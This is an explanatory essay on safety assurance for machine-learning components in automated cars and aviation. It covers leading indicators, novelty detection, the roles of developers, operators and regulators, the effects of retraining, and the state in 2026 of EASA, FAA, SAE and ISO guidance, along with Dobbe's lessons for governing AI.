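The company would take years to notice this by counting collisions. If its cars drive a million miles a month, it can expect a collision every five months instead of every ten, and it couldn't tell those two rates apart from a handful of collisions. But encounters would rise from 10,000 a month to 20,000, which the company could see within days.

The number of encounters is a leading indicator, a measurement that shows risk rising before an accident happens. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) includes among its lessons from Leveson that systems tend to drift towards higher risk and that leading indicators can reveal the drift. Leveson derives her indicators from the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. For each assumption, engineers decide how to keep it true, how to check it, and what to do if it fails.

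In the aborted-landing example, the designers assumed that sideslip at altitude roughly matches the crosswind at the landing site. The operator could compare the two after every landing, and a growing difference would be a warning long before an aircraft ran out of fuel. Somebody also has to review the results. Uber recorded its vehicle operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

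Makers of automated vehicles use a more numerical version, the safety performance indicator. It is central to UL 4600, a standard that uses the safety case to assess autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful or false.

For the car, one claim is that the camera misses at most one person in 10,000. That is about one miss a month, so the radar brake should have to rescue somebody about 0.9 times a month. Suppose the company sets an alarm threshold of four rescues in a month. If the claim is true and the misses are independent, chance alone will reach the threshold about once in six years. Rescues will reach it in 98 percent of months if the camera's miss rate has risen tenfold, but in only 11 percent if the rate has doubled. A lower threshold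 would catch smaller changes but raise more false alarms.

The company also can't count the people that both sensors miss. If fog weakens both the camera and the radar, the number of rescues could fall while the danger rises.

### Finding cases nobody expected

Indicators cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The National Academies committee points out that a system in an open world will meet new kinds of object even inside its operational design domain. It therefore calls for an "outer loop" around the learned component:

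1. Detect that an object is unlike those in the training data.
2. Work out what it is, and collect examples for both training and verification.
3. Retrain the component.
4. Change the rest of the system where necessary.
5. Verify the result.

For the scooters, the fourth step matters as much as the third, because a detector that recognises a scooter rider won't prevent a collision if the rider's predicted path is still based on walking speed.

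Detection is the weakest step. The committee explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can miss a difference that didn't matter in training. A person standing on a scooter differs from one standing on a pavement mainly in speed, which a single image doesn't show, so the detector may classify the rider as a pedestrian with high confidence and raise no alarm. Developers can test a novelty detector on unusual objects held back from training, but the result has the same weakness as a test of whether the car has left its domain.

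The company therefore needs other ways to find new cases, such as reviewing sudden braking, complaints from the public and incidents where radar detected something the cameras missed. Collecting images and retraining could take months, so it also needs a temporary measure, such as lowering the cars' speed on streets with many scooters. Similarly, the committee advises that a car should give a very large margin to a single unfamiliar object that might move.

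### Developer, operator and regulator

The loop works only if particular people are responsible for its steps and receive the information they need. A short control structure for the scooter problem might look like this:

| Controller | Duty | Feedback needed | Example of an unsafe control action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Maintain the list of assumptions; retrain and verify the detector | Recordings of new cases and indicator results from every operator | Releases a retrained detector after testing it only on scooters |
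| Operator | Keep the cars within their domain; maintain the sensors; restrict service when an indicator crosses its threshold | Notice of what each update changes; reports from staff and the public | Keeps full speed on streets where scooters have become common |
| Regulator | Approve changes; restrict or suspend service | Incident reports, indicator results, and some information that does not come from the company | Approves a major change as if it were minor |

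Waymo both develops and operates its cars, so its recordings don't have to leave the company. An airline usually buys its equipment from another company. Unless the contract requires the airline to share its recordings, the developer may never learn that its component is performing poorly.

In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators can ask applicants. One is how the company will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Another is what expertise, test evidence and audit access the authority itself needs. These questions cover most of the regulator's row in the table, but not how much decline in performance should lead to a restriction.

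Dobbe describes three sources of feedback on a system in service, and each has known weaknesses. Audits check whether people are enforcing the safety constraints, but people may change their behaviour when they expect an audit. Accident investigators may stop at the first convincing root cause. Staff may not use a reporting system if it is confusing, if nobody follows up, or if they fear that a report will be used against them.

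Uber's testing programme depended too heavily on reports. Dobbe recommends a "just culture", in which the process for judging risky acts is separate from performance reviews and allows appeals. Such a culture might produce more reports, but randomly checking the recordings would have been a better way to find a distracted operator who worked alone.

### When does a retrained model count as new?

When engineers change hand-written software, they can trace which requirements and lines of code the change affects and focus their tests there. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that they can't do this for a neural network, because the requirements specify neither the training process nor the network's weights.

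A retrained detector can miss fewer people overall and still increase the risk to some of them. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of the 10,000 people in a test set and the retrained one misses 60. Twenty of those 60 might be people whom the old detector found. If all twenty use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for them, so engineers need to compare the two versions' results for each person as well as their totals.

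Retraining also makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete. The company's cars take three months to collect the 30,000 clean encounters needed to demonstrate the camera's miss rate, so a company that releases a new model every month will replace each version before it has enough evidence from the road. It can test the new detector on recordings of earlier encounters, because the old detector's output did not affect whether people were there. This works less well for a learned controller, because its commands change what happens next.

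Civil aviation mostly keeps the safety analysis valid by freezing the model. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, explain that an airline can gather data in flight, but the developer can use it to change the software only through further development and recertification. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in use. A learned system fits existing certification more easily because the model in service is the one the engineers tested. Approval of a learning system would have to cover how it changes, with checks that continue throughout its service.

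The distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine how often developers may replace a learned model. Even a fixed model needs monitoring, because it is still subject to distribution shift.

Under the EU's AI Act, the high-risk systems it covers directly need a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the developer specified and had assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. Under a similar rule for the car, retraining on new scooter images could be approved in advance, provided that the retrained detector passes a fixed set of tests.

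The hazard analysis needs reopening when a change affects one of its assumptions. Adding more training images of pedestrians may not affect any. Adding a "scooter rider" label probably does, because the path prediction then receives a label it has never had to handle. Extending the cars' domain to faster roads certainly does, even if the model stays the same.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but EASA had not published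 it by September.

According to a summary in 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, the proposal includes a risk assessment that grades hazards from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact). The grade helps determine how rigorously the developer must assure the system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a separate operational design domain for the learned component. This gives an airline specific limits to monitor, since an aircraft may be allowed to fly in conditions that its learned component was never trained for.

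EASA is also preparing guidance for more independent systems. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper on reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent.

The main industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's process standard will be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE once listed a target date of 31 December 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then gave June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reported that the document was still in draft in October, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

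*New Publication* (Taylor, 2026) announces ED-038, a EUROCAE report on how well ARP4754B and ARP4761A suit new kinds of aircraft. The report identifies where engineers may need to adapt the two practices and proposes further work to supplement them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL 4600 dates from 2020, and its third edition added self-driving trucks in 2023.

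These documents differ in how much of the system a developer has to analyse:

| Document | Scope of the analysis |
| --- | --- |
| EASA's proposal | The learned component and the people who use it, with a link to the wider safety assessment |
| FAA roadmap | Mainly the assurance of AI, within the existing process for the aircraft; it is a plan and sets no requirements |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Mainly the learned component and the equipment that contains it |
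| ED-038 | The whole aircraft, though the announcement does not mention machine learning |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI parts of a vehicle, using safety requirements that come from an analysis of the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | The whole vehicle, including how people operate and maintain it |

A developer could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still build an unsafe car if the analysis of the vehicle missed a hazard. This division of labour is reasonable, but somebody else has to do the wider analysis well. AIR6913, the draft SAE guidance on STPA, would help them do so in aviation if it is approved.

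*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* objects instead that neither EASA's proposal nor ED-324 has a criterion for deciding whether the document governing an AI system is complete. That is a demanding standard, since STPA has no proof of completeness either. It is more realistic for a developer to state the assumptions and monitor them.

### What aviation could lose

Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety, AI or both, who had worked in aviation for 22 years on average. They identified eleven risks of bringing AI into the industry. The paper's title contrasts the orderly world of certified aircraft with air traffic control, where people make quick judgements under pressure. One interviewee called air traffic control "barely controlled chaos".

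The industry changes slowly. A manufacturer may spend five years researching and testing a component, then change it only if something goes badly wrong. Hayes and Skogstad cite an argument that airliners are reliable partly because their designs stay stable for many flight hours, which gives problems time to appear. Regulators told them that AI developers might release new versions before anybody had assessed how the last one performed. The monthly detector updates raise the same problem, which could make certification much less informative even if nobody formally relaxes a rule.

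Other risks concern people. If airliners fly with one pilot, a new pilot can't learn as a first officer beside a captain and must already have a captain's skills. AI specialists from other industries may not realise how much attention aviation gives to rare cases. Crews may also come to rely on equipment that isn't certified for that use. One interviewee reported that pilots already use attractive but uncertified systems as their main source of information, despite instructions not to.

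Two of the interviewees' technical claims are too strong. One said that machine learning does not remember special cases and turns everything into general rules, but large networks can memorise individual examples. The better-founded worry is that training on average error gives rare cases little weight. Another interviewee thought it almost impossible to work back from an undesirable outcome to what should change. That may be true of a network's internal workings, but the Tempe investigators learned a great deal from the labels and predicted paths that Uber's system had recorded.

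Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are or will be, and eight of the participants worked in Europe. The study is more useful as a source of assumptions to check. For example, an airline that introduces a learned warning system could check whether pilots use it as the designers intended, instead of assuming that they follow the manual.

Hayes and Skogstad also write that aviation bans machine learning during flight. They mean that software can't keep learning in flight, since they accept that an aircraft can carry software with a fixed set of data. Their claim that aviation permits AI only in tasks unrelated to safety is too broad, because EASA had created a certification route for machine learning three years before their study appeared. That route, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), is a special condition, a set of requirements for a new feature that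 the ordinary rules don't cover.

The later proposal goes further, because its hazard grades include deaths. Regulators wouldn't need such grades if they allowed AI only where it could do no harm. But the headline of an undated article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggests that no AI system had completed the approval process at the time. The claim that AI is allowed only where it can do no harm is therefore closer to the truth about equipment in service on civil aircraft than about the rules. It doesn't cover military aircraft such as the XQ-58A.

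### Lessons for governing AI

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI well beyond transport. The first is that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots receive live measurements and know how to respond to changes. A facial recognition system can be highly accurate and still do serious harm if the people using it want to persecute someone.

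The other lessons, on causes, probabilities, operators, software, drift and blame, share the point that governments should look beyond the model. Dobbe's main example outside transport is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. They used a risk classification system to help decide whom to suspect. Dobbe argues that the system used illegitimate information, had no safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. A lower error rate would have spared some families, but those still wrongly accused would have needed a quick and effective way to appeal.

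Dobbe's 2025 paper criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for defining an AI system as models plus parts such as interfaces and filters. This definition leaves out the people who use the system. Dobbe also expects the AI Act's product standards to be too narrow, because they focus on technical measures. EASA's proposal is a partial exception, since it responds to the Act but also covers human factors.

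Dobbe argues that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because people can set safety requirements only for a particular use and a general-purpose model has none. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that calls a model safe for everything, but a weaker reason to call such models fundamentally unsafe, as Dobbe partly does. By the same argument, nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where it will be used. A team that puts a general-purpose model into a vehicle could treat it as a black box, as the XQ-58A's analysts treated their neural networks, and judge the protections around it.
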